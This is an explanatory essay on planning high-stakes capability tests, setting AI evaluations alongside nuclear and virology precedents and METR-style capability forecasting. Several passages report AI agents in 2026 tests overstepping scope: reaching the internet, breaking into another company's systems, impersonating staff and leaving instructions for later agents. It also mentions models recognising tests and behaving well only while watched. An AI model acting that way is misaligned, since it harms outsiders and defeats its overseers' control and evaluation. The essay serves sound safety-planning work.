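# Deciding whether to run a high-stakes capability test whose outcome cannot be predicted

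## How a capability test can itself cause harm

A capability test measures what a system can do at its best, rather than what it usually does. Weapons designers use such tests to learn how much energy a bomb releases, virologists to learn whether an altered virus spreads more easily, and AI developers to learn whether a model can break into a computer network without human help. Most of these tests are harmless whatever they show, but a few are dangerous because the result the testers are looking for can also be the event people fear. For example, designers get valuable data when a bomb far exceeds its calculated yield, but they get it from an explosion that is too strong. The people in charge have to decide whether to run the test before they know the outcome, and they usually want to run it because they don't know the outcome.

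In AI, the difficulty comes from how a capability test is defined. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines it as a test that produces an upper bound on the score a given model will reach on some measure of risk in a given setting. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model plants in a company's code each month. Testers don't want to count real backdoors, so they construct a proxy task that resembles the harmful one or contains easier parts of it, push the model to do as well as it can on the proxy, and extrapolate. The upper bound is of little use unless they push hard. But pushing the model hard on a task close to the real one brings the test closer to the event whose likelihood they want to measure.

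How close a test comes to causing the harm it measures depends on the field. A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause severe harm in use or misuse, such as breaking into computer networks unaided. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. In biology, many of the remaining constraints are physical. A model that writes a good laboratory protocol has not made a virus, and CSIS notes that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work. Computer intrusions happen entirely online, so a model that demonstrates one in a test has carried one out, and the demonstration differs from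 an attack in little more than the choice of target.

### Terms

*Elicitation* means trying to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, training or the removal of safeguards. One simple method is to let the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computation.

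In a test with *reduced safeguards*, the testers switch off filters or monitors that the public product uses. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran in July 2026 with some of the developers' misuse filters off. This makes sense for measurement, because a filter that blocks an attempt also hides the model's ability. But the same filter might have stopped the model from harming an outsider during the test.

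A *test environment* is the set of computers, networks, accounts and rules that a test should stay within, such as a simulated company network with dummy accounts and no internet connection. The environment testers build can differ from the one they intended. OpenAI (2026) describes tests by an outside firm, Irregular, in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

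A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits what a tested model can access. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the software that runs the model stays outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it, so a command to delete files deletes only files inside the sandbox. AISI grades isolation separately for the tools a model may use, the host machine and the network. A sandbox can therefore protect the host machine well and still allow internet access.

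*Scope* means the targets and actions that a test permits. The prompt in AISI's July challenge identified the simulated networks that the models could attack and named several other systems as off limits. The models worked as *agents*, meaning they used tools and took many steps without a person directing each one.

When judging a test plan, it helps to distinguish the sandbox, which is a barrier around the agent, from the scope, which is what the agent is permitted to do. If the testers have deliberately connected the sandbox to the internet, an agent can exceed its scope without escaping, and an assurance that nothing escaped then gives an affected outsider very little information. Scope can also be partly unwritten. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from three US government standards and security agencies, defines a control incident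 as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, "explicit or implicit", on the intended task or on human oversight. This definition seems right for assigning responsibility after an incident, but it is less helpful beforehand because a monitor cannot enforce a limit that nobody has written down.

### Four kinds of harm

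*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gave an early statement of the problem. The paper mainly argues for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, but it also lists hazards that come from conducting the tests and reporting them. These hazards, together with one that the paper classes as a limitation of testing, fall into four kinds when sorted by how the test leads to harm.

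A capability test can cause harm most directly when the system acts on the world while the test is running. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a test of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, in which testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. They warn of modest harms, such as distress to people hired online, but also that a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself and spread could end with the model doing so. They put harm during testing last of four hazards, in a single paragraph, and recommended safety protocols "where necessary". Such harm has since occurred. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that in October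 agents in another firm's test probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff.

A test can also create something dangerous. To find out how capable a model could become in the wrong hands, researchers sometimes train it further in the harmful skill, which leaves them with a model that has that skill. According to Shevlane and colleagues, applying a standard training method to an existing model adds little to what others could already do. They consider work that would count as a research contribution in its own right more serious, and compare it to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists alter a virus to give it new or stronger properties. They suggest that such work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. An agent misbehaving on a network can be cut off, at least in principle, but a trained model or an altered virus still exists after the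 test stops, and someone has to guard it or destroy it.

The third way a test can cause harm is that other people learn something from it that helps them do harm. Knowing only the result can be enough. Shevlane and colleagues repeat the observation that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Someone else can also train a model on the test questions, and an elicitation technique that took experts months to find will probably work on similar models elsewhere. A developer may also learn from a competitor's results that it is falling behind, and cut its own safety work to catch up.

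Other developers and governments need some of the same information to protect themselves, so secrecy is not an obvious remedy. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes findings from methods: a company or country may well want to tell others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share. Shevlane and colleagues similarly sketch a policy under which developers report that a model has passed certain thresholds, set high enough to reveal little detail. Both proposals are weak in cases like the bomb example, where the finding itself was the secret.

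Finally, a test can produce a falsely reassuring result that leads someone to make a bad decision. Shevlane and colleagues call this overtrust and treat it as a limitation of testing, but it is also a harm, because the decision-maker might have been more cautious without the test. The result may mislead because the testers failed to bring out an ability the model had. For example, GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason in steps considerably improved its performance. The developer may also have trained the model on the test itself, by accident or to pass an audit, in which case a good result no longer indicates low risk. A model that can recognise a test could also behave well only while it is being tested.

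The score may also leave out important differences in what the agent did. *Log analysis* means reading the full record of an agent's actions during a run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository. A test that counts only completed tasks gives both the same score. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A high score proves that the ability exists if the agent earned it honestly, but a low score shows only that these testers did not find it with these methods.

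Precautions against one of these harms can make another worse. If the testers cut the internet connection and leave every filter on, the system is less likely to affect outsiders, but a low score is then weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with the same model. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and, after the failures of 2026, should not try to. It recommends that testers disclose the limits of their results instead. This is reasonable advice, but it only works if people read those limits along with the score.

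### Three kinds of ignorance

When testers say that they cannot predict an outcome, they may mean quite different things. Suppose they list the possible outcomes of a test from 1 to n, and give each a probability p and an amount of harm h. The expected harm is then

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ.

They may be unsure of the probabilities, have left an outcome off the list, or have taken the probabilities from a wrong theory.

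When testers know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, they need to measure those probabilities and leave a margin of safety. For example, if an agent that might contact a real website has completed 100 runs without doing so, the testers can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 3% per run, because a true rate of 3% would produce such a clean record only about one time in twenty. After 1,000 clean runs, this upper bound falls to 0.3%. More runs lower the bound slowly, and for a catastrophic outcome no practical number will lower it enough. It is then better to reduce h, the harm that the outcome could do, for instance by replacing a real target with a copy.

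An outcome that nobody listed adds nothing to the estimated risk. Estimating the listed probabilities more carefully does not fix this, and repeating the test may not either, since nobody is looking for the missing event. The useful precautions are those that work without knowing what will happen: a small first exposure, barriers that hold whatever the system attempts, and a way of noticing anything unusual. Reviewers from outside the project can lengthen the list but cannot show that it is complete. In July 2026, AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. AISI discovered the activity because its general security monitoring flagged odd data leaving a machine. It had no monitor built to watch that test as it ran.

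An error in the theory behind the odds is harder to deal with, because more data can make it look better supported. The calculation about clean runs assumes that the runs are independent and conditions stay the same. In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, so one run could change the next, and counting the runs as separate would have overstated the evidence. Forecasting from small models to large ones has a similar weakness, because some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, as Shevlane and colleagues point out. The response is to have someone reach the estimate by a different method, to identify the assumptions that would overturn it if false, and to allow for *argument failure*, the possibility that the reasoning behind a risk estimate is wrong.

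Testers who are unsure of the odds normally know it and give a wide range. But they can also give a narrow range with a good deal of confidence when their list of possible outcomes is incomplete or their theory is mistaken. A precise estimate is therefore not enough reason on its own to approve a test.

### The order of the decisions

Decisions about a high-stakes test have a natural order because most of them depend on the one before. The testers first state what they expect to happen and what assumptions they are making. For an AI model, this includes a forecast of what it will be able to do. Next they put an upper bound on the harm the test could cause, allowing for the chance that their argument for that bound is wrong. They need both steps before they can weigh what they would learn against the possible harm. A result that would change no later decision does not justify even a small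 chance of severe harm.

The team decides who approves the test after this weighing, because the approver needs a definite case to accept or reject. This decision should come before the expensive preparations, which create pressure to go ahead. The team then prepares the test environment to contain the worst case, which may be much larger than the expected one. Last, it runs the test in stages under stopping rules fixed in advance, starting with the smallest exposure that would be informative. If any stage produces a surprising result, the team returns to the prediction, because all the later decisions relied on it.

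## Stating the prediction and the assumptions it rests on

A team needs to write its prediction down before the test to be able to return to it after a surprise, because people who know a result tend to remember having half expected it. The written prediction can be short. It includes the result the testers expect, the largest result they consider credible, the assumptions behind both, and what would happen, and to whom, if each assumption were false.

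Most of the effort goes into the last entry. The testers need to find the *load-bearing assumptions*, the ones whose failure would overturn the prediction that the test is safe. Most other assumptions will hardly matter. To find the load-bearing ones, the testers suppose that one assumption is false, keep the others, and work out the result again. If the new result is still harmless, they can leave that assumption as it is. Otherwise they have to check it by some means other than the test itself, or change the plan so that safety no longer depends on it.

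A key assumption in AISI's July 2026 challenge was that the agents would use their internet access only to download tools. An assumption like this takes a minute to write down once someone has noticed it, but the assumptions that cause the most trouble are often ones nobody remembers making.

### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the designers' prediction at five to six megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), but the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

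The designers had misjudged the fuel. About 40% of its lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. They knew that neutrons from the explosion would make lithium-6 produce more fusion fuel, but their model left out the effect of neutrons on lithium-7, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article on the safety of a particle collider, explains. The omission was easier to make than it now looks because slow neutrons do not break lithium-7 apart, but a hydrogen bomb produces many fast neutrons, which do. The lithium-7 released tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses very readily, so material that the designers had counted as nearly inert became fuel. *The Black Hole Case* instead describes lithium-7 turning into lithium-6, but on either account the model left out a reaction that affected more than half of the lithium.

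The designers had also recently predicted a hydrogen test accurately. In November 1952, they expected about 10 megatons from Ivy Mike, and it yielded 10.4. But Mike needed a cryogenic cooling plant, whereas Bravo was the first American test of a "dry" lithium fuel, so the accurate forecast for Mike provided no evidence about lithium-7. Tests that share an assumption are not independent checks on it, and the same mistake also affected Castle Romeo later in March. Romeo yielded 11 megatons, which *The Black Hole Case* gives as triple the prediction and attributes to the same assumptions.

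Sources disagree about whether anyone had allowed for a yield as large as Bravo's. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), written by a historian, gives 6 megatons as the maximum prediction. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history for the US Defense Department, cites a radio telegram of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave 15 megatons as an upper limit, "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The telegram reportedly also gave a substantially lower most probable yield, which may be the 6 megatons usually quoted. The history warrants some scepticism, because Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and the book defends the test's organisers on many points, but a dated telegram is good evidence.

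The practical reason for writing down the largest credible result separately from the expected one is that doing so can save lives. The joint military and civilian task force that ran the test had a rule to protect people against the maximum possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance based on his own upper limit, which was higher than 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

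#### The assumption about fallout

The people who suffered most were far beyond the blast's reach. Radioactive fallout harmed them, and the fallout forecast depended on a different assumption.

A bomb that explodes at the surface pulverises the ground and draws the debris up into its cloud. The planners supposed that debris reaching the stratosphere, which begins at about 60,000 feet (18 kilometres) in the tropics, would do no harm nearby. At the usual settling rate of 5,000 feet an hour, it would need

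60,000 ÷ 5,000 = 12 hours

to reach the surface, and by then it would have dispersed and lost much of its radioactivity. The forecasters therefore treated the source of dangerous fallout as a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. They left out the head of the mushroom cloud.

They based this on Mike, the only earlier American explosion above a megaton. *BRAVO Shot, Operation CASTLE* (1954), a memorandum that Joint Task Force Seven's commander and scientific director signed six weeks after Bravo, records that monitors had accounted for only about 5% of Mike's debris. The rest might have stayed in the stratosphere or fallen into the sea, which nobody had surveyed for it. Scientists first used the ocean surface as a fallout trap two months after Bravo, during a later test in the series.

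The planners did not fully trust the theory, so they added safety margins. They counted fallout over the first 12 hours instead of six and widened the danger sector from 10 degrees on each side to 15. They also included particles down to 70 micrometres across, where earlier studies had suggested a limit of 100, and this alone doubled the area marked as dangerous. All three margins made the forecast more cautious, but the column in the model was still 15 miles wide. If the model had the wrong source for the fallout, no reasonable adjustment of these figures would have corrected the forecast.

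Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across on top of the lower atmosphere. It dropped particles up to 500 micrometres wide on Rongelap Atoll, and large particles fall fast. Potentially lethal fallout reached the atoll's northern islands, 110 miles from the explosion, within five hours. To fall from 60,000 feet in that time, debris must average 12,000 feet an hour, more than twice the rate in the plan.

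Kunkle and Ristvet go further and argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the expected yield. They point to Castle Union, a 7-megaton test whose cloud was 45 miles wide after ten minutes, and call this not greatly different from Bravo. That seems generous, since Bravo's cloud was 75 miles wide by then, but 45 miles is still three times the forecast width. The doses also support their argument. The task force estimated that people on Rongelap received 100 to 130 roentgens, a measure of radiation exposure. If the dose had fallen in proportion to the yield, a 6-megaton explosion would have given them roughly 40 to 50 roentgens, still more than ten times the 3.9 that the task force permitted its own personnel. Correcting the lithium error would therefore have reduced the harm without making the test safe.

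#### The decision to fire

Before Mike, the task force removed all its own people from the test atoll and took the population of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited place, aboard a ship. It also had oceanographers and engineers consider whether the explosion could set off a tsunami. Nothing went wrong, and planners concluded from this one test that the fears about fallout had been unrealistic, although most of Mike's debris was unaccounted for. With less money available for Castle, they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. According to the 1954 memorandum, people were left where they were before Bravo because "no significant fallout was expected on inhabited areas".

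The weather decision relied on the same model. At midnight before the test, the forecasters told the commanders that winds at about 20,000 feet would blow towards Rongelap and Rongerik, another inhabited atoll, but too slowly to carry significant debris that far. At 4:30 the radiation safety staff recommended that the task force's ships keep at least 50 nautical miles away on the south-eastern side, instead of at least 30. The bomb went off at 6:45. Kunkle and Ristvet say the forecasters were largely correct about the slow winds, because the islands' fallout came from much higher up. The forecasters had considered the risk to Rongelap, but they assumed a fallout source that was far too small.

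The winds would have been somewhat better on 27 or 28 February, and the bomb was ready, but the commander had orders not to fire before 1 March.

Kunkle and Ristvet explain that the Danger Area around the test site was mainly a security zone, meant to keep foreign observers from learning the yields, though many accounts assume it marked where fallout might land. Planners first drew its eastern edge just west of Rongelap, then moved it further west so that the islanders could keep fishing and gathering food at Ailinginae, a neighbouring atoll. For radiation safety, the task force drew a separate wedge of ocean according to the wind and searched it for ships. The search missed a Japanese tuna boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru* or *Lucky Dragon*, about 85 miles east of the explosion and 25 miles outside the Danger Area. Fallout covered the boat and its crew of 23, who developed radiation sickness.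 The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese accounts attribute his death to the radiation, while American doctors blamed infection from the many transfusions he needed because of the test.

#### Reading the warning signs

Once the cloud had spread, the task force could have discovered its mistake within hours. At 14:50 that day, an automatic meter on Rongerik, where 28 American servicemen ran a weather station, went above its maximum reading of 100 milliroentgens (0.1 roentgens) an hour. Officers suspected a faulty instrument, partly because an aircraft they believed was near Rongerik had found no radiation. The aircraft had actually flown elsewhere. The reading also did not alarm them because they were measuring more than 100 milliroentgens an hour on their own ships.

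A radiation officer who landed the next day measured 1.8 roentgens an hour outside one of the men's buildings, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency's report on the Castle series. That was 18 times the meter's maximum reading. A destroyer began taking people off Rongelap on the morning of 3 March, two days after the explosion.

A written entry for the failure of the fallout assumption could have helped here. It would have named the islands at risk and the first sign of trouble, a high reading on Rongerik. The planners would then have had a reason to send a meter with a higher range, and the officers a reason to believe its readings. They would also have needed a dose at which to evacuate islanders. The Defense Nuclear Agency recounts that the task force left about 400 people on Ailuk Atoll mainly because their expected dose was below 20 roentgens, a limit it used for the crews of its sampling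 aircraft.

The written record also helps when people explain what went wrong. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. But Joint Task Force Seven found that the forecast had been essentially correct, with a normal error of about 10 degrees at the heights that mattered. A team that blames the wind will ask for better forecasts for the next test, and may keep the wrong model of the cloud.

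### The mousepox experiment, 2001

Bravo's designers had at least predicted a number that the result could contradict. In the Australian mousepox experiment, published in 2001, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues altered the mousepox virus in the hope of making infected mice infertile, as a way to control mouse populations. The altered virus killed mice of a breed that normally resists mousepox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a paper on research findings that could enable harm, recounts that the virus also killed mice vaccinated against its ordinary form.

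The prediction depended on the assumption that the alteration would leave the animals' immune protection working. The team was studying fertility and had least reason to worry about resistant or vaccinated mice, so they might not have examined this assumption closely. Asking what would happen if it failed would have changed the subject from pest control to vaccines, and from mice to people, because mousepox is related to smallpox.

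Other scientists soon argued that earlier research on how viruses interact with the immune system had made the result predictable. They may be right, but the relevant papers are much easier to find once the result is known. It would be fairer to give reviewers the plan and the earlier literature without the result, and count how many predict a deadlier virus. Before an experiment, a team can similarly ask a specialist from a neighbouring field to look for reasons an assumption might be false. An immunologist with no interest in mouse control would have been a good choice here.

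As far as is known, the experiment harmed no one outside the laboratory. The dispute was about publication. Critics feared that someone could apply the finding to smallpox and defeat the vaccine. The Australian government decided that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the modified virus could be. This argument is strong if the result was surprising, because other researchers could then make the same discovery by accident. If specialists could have predicted it, they needed the warning less, and secrecy would have achieved less. Publication still confirmed that the idea worked, which would help someone planning harm.

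The researchers had not predicted an unwelcome outcome, so they had no reason to agree beforehand on who would see one, and they had to decide after they had the result. For a test that could produce dangerous knowledge, the entry on what happens if an assumption fails should therefore state who will learn of the failure and when.

### Starfish Prime, 1962

The United States went ahead with Starfish Prime, a nuclear test in space, even though scientists disagreed about its effects. On 9 July 1962 it exploded a warhead of about 1.4 megatons some 250 miles above Johnston Island in the Pacific. Scientists knew that the Earth's magnetic field holds charged particles in zones called the Van Allen belts. They also knew from smaller explosions in 1958 that a bomb could add electrons to these belts, but they disagreed about how many the field would hold and for how long.

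British astronomers, including Bernard Lovell, objected to the test because they feared lasting interference with the belts. American officials expected little effect. President Kennedy told reporters that James Van Allen, the physicist who had discovered the belts, did not think the test would affect them.

The explosion created an intense new belt of electrons, part of which lasted for years. The radiation degraded the solar cells and electronics of satellites that passed through it. The damaged satellites included Ariel 1, Britain's first, and the American TRAAC and Transit 4B. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion, failed within months.

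Before Starfish Prime, unlike Bravo, outsiders had identified the uncertain assumption and argued about it in public, which was itself evidence that it could be wrong. When competent people dispute an assumption the prediction depends on, the written prediction should give both forecasts and work out the consequences of the worse one, even if the team thinks it unlikely. For Starfish Prime, that would have meant listing the satellites in orbit, their owners and the radiation they could tolerate. The public assurances were also too vague to score, since people can argue indefinitely over whether an effect counts as small. A forecast of how many electrons there would be, and for how many weeks, would have been plainly wrong, which would have made the error easier to learn from.

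### The predictions compared

Bravo needs two columns below, because its yield and its fallout depended on different assumptions.

| | Bravo: yield | Bravo: fallout | Mousepox | Starfish Prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | About 6 megatons | No significant fallout on inhabited islands | Infertile mice, with resistant and vaccinated animals surviving | Little effect on the radiation belts |
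| Load-bearing assumption | Lithium-7 adds almost nothing to the yield | Debris in the stratosphere stays there until it is nearly harmless | The altered virus leaves immune protection working | The magnetic field holds few of the bomb's electrons for long |
| Result | 15 megatons | Heavy fallout on Rongelap and its neighbours | Deaths among resistant and vaccinated mice | An intense new belt of electrons |
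| Margin | 2.5 times the prediction | A source about 100 miles wide instead of 15 | Death instead of survival; no numerical forecast | No agreed figure; part of the belt lasted for years |
| Who bore the harm | The same people as the fallout, through higher doses | Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen | Laboratory mice; no known human casualties | Owners and users of satellites, including Britain |

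The islanders, the fishermen and the British satellite scientists had no say in the predictions whose errors harmed them. The people who write a prediction usually know their own exposure well, as the task force did when it moved its ships, but they know much less about who else could be affected. For each assumption the prediction depends on, the team therefore needs to identify who would be harmed if it were wrong, and may have to look for those people before the test.

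### What famous failures leave out

We cannot conclude from these histories that predictions about dangerous tests usually fail, because people remember these tests for having surprised their designers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tests produce a serious surprise, and that historians write about half of the surprising tests and about one in a hundred of the others. Their books will then cover 10 surprising tests and about 10 ordinary ones, so a reader would put the rate of surprise at 50% when it is really 2%.

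Kunkle and Ristvet count 67 American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and describe Bravo as the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians. The rate of such harm in those tests was therefore one in 67, or about 1.5%. That figure underestimates how often predictions failed, because many failures hurt nobody. Romeo exceeded its expected yield by a larger proportion than Bravo did, and in a 1956 test a bomber missed its target by about four miles. The figure may also be too low for a first attempt at something new, since the 67 include smaller and more familiar bombs. But Mike was a first attempt of the most ambitious kind, and its yield came out close to the forecast, which is why discussions of failed predictions rarely cite it.

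Ignored warnings have the same problem. Some from before Bravo now look decisive. Harold Plank, who had directed the collection of air samples at Mike, reported in July 1953 that debris might have fallen from the head of its cloud. Thomas Shipman, who headed the health division at Los Alamos, wrote that year that nobody could be certain fallout would miss inhabited islands. But the task force's weather officer, Elbert Pate, wrongly warned that large bombs could set off self-sustaining storms. He also insisted that the stratosphere would trap most of the debris, so he wanted to relax the requirement for favourable winds. A commander reading these papers in February 1954 did not know which would prove right, but he could have noticed that the consequences of error were unequal. An unnecessary evacuation would have wasted money and caused the islanders hardship, whereas leaving them in place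 would have exposed them to fallout if Plank was right.

These cases are therefore good evidence of how predictions fail. A correct forecast in one test may provide no evidence about a new assumption in the next, and a safety margin may not cover an error in the model it is added to. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure is possible and to justify checking for it. But because these cases were chosen for their surprises, they cannot show how often such failures happen, and adding another, such as the 2006 TGN1412 drug trial that left six volunteers critically ill, would not change that.

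A testing organisation can get a better estimate by filing every written prediction before its test and scoring them all afterwards, including the unremarkable ones. It should decide in advance what counts as a serious surprise, or people will be tempted to excuse awkward results. The estimate will improve slowly, as it does with an agent's clean runs. After 30 tests without a serious surprise, the organisation could conclude with the same 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 10%, and this would apply to the next test only if it resembled the earlier ones. Bravo differed from Mike in its fuel, and that difference determined its yield.

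## Forecasting what an AI model will be able to do in the test

An AI model changes between tests, as the fuel did between Mike and Bravo. The developer trains a larger model or trains the old one for longer, and the testers give the model better tools, so a clean record with the previous model is only partly relevant. Testers therefore need to forecast what the new model could do at its best. They can forecast this from trends across earlier models, milder versions of the dangerous task, results from partway through training, and expert opinion.

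### Trends across earlier models

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If the horizon is H today and doubles every D months, then after t months it will be

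H × 2^(t/D).

The forecast assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue, and that the planned test resembles the tasks in the trend.

Estimates of D have fallen as newer models have come out. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*, a forum essay, gives METR's estimates of the doubling time as about seven months for 2019 to 2025, about four months from 2024 onward, and about three months for 2025 alone. METR warns that extrapolations from short periods are not robust, but extrapolating from a long period underestimates future capabilities if progress has sped up. AISI also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks, from about eight months in late 2025 to under five in early 2026, and then reported that new models were ahead of the faster trend too.

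Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's first revision of 2026, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of developers' computation. But a METR study inside the AI company Anthropic suggests that growth has sped up so far. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the result. The estimate was higher than an earlier figure of 1.7 partly because METR included unreleased models. A developer about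 to test an unreleased model should therefore be wary of a trend based only on public ones.

The horizons matter as much as their growth rate for a safety decision, but they are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

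The same multiple of task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An AI system can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

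In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The best models had already reached that range, so the trend was least reliable for the models whose abilities caused the most concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

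AI models also perform much less impressively on ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. Success depended on the kind of task as well as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that extrapolating from METR's plot greatly overestimates what AI can do in practice.

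Naam's case is good for office and research work but less reassuring for a dangerous test. Breaking into a computer is more like a benchmark task than most research is, because the goal is clear and the agent can check whether it has succeeded. The agent may also need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92), even though a 50% horizon could make it look incapable.

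### Precursor tests and partial results

A precursor test is a milder version of the dangerous task. For example, testers might have a model attack a single isolated machine with a known weakness before letting it attack a whole simulated network. If the model fails, they infer that it couldn't compromise the network, and that somewhat more capable successors will be safe to test too.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains what this inference assumes. The easier skill must exist, be measurable, and appear early enough for someone to notice it before the dangerous one appears. If the gap between the two is smaller than expected, a model could acquire both between two scheduled tests. More frequent tests would help with that, but not if both skills appeared together, perhaps because a better elicitation method improved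 both, or if the model found a route to the dangerous result that did not require the easier skill.

Developers can also test copies of a model saved during training, known as checkpoints, and extrapolate to the finished model. This assumes that the remaining training will improve the model gradually, but success on a long task can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill does not. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get all of them right, and each succeeds independently with probability p. It completes the task with probability p²⁰:

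| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If a checkpoint has probability p of getting each step right, the formula p²⁰ estimates its chance of completing a 20-step task. At 80% per step, that is about 1%, so the checkpoint looks almost harmless if testers record only completed tasks. Recording how far each attempt got would give them more warning. Even then, the formula may give too low a forecast, because an agent that notices a mistake and tries again will do better than it predicts. The forecast may also be too low because testers tend to spend less effort eliciting a checkpoint's abilities than the finished model's.

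Checkpoints can also show how a model tends to behave. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a summary of Japanese press coverage, describes how OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or stop training. But an agent can also do harm during training, so these early tests need their own precautions.

### Expert forecasts

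Experts can consider factors that past trends don't reflect, such as a new training method. The accuracy of their forecasts depends on whether they know the current state of the field and revise their views quickly enough.

The METR study at Anthropic surprised several experts. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development). He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of Greenblatt's range only just meets the bottom of METR's. But Mowshowitz picked out these forecasts after the result, so, like the famous failures among nuclear tests, they cannot show how often experts are wrong.

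Being close to the work does not guarantee a better forecast. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because how fast one person works is not the same as how fast the whole company works.

An expert forecast is most useful to a test team when it is specific enough to score. "Very capable at hacking" is too vague. The team could ask several people, separately, for the probability that this model will complete a named task within 50 attempts using the planned tools. It could also ask each of them for the hardest task they think the model has a 5% chance of completing. If the answers differ widely, the team should plan for the highest credible one.

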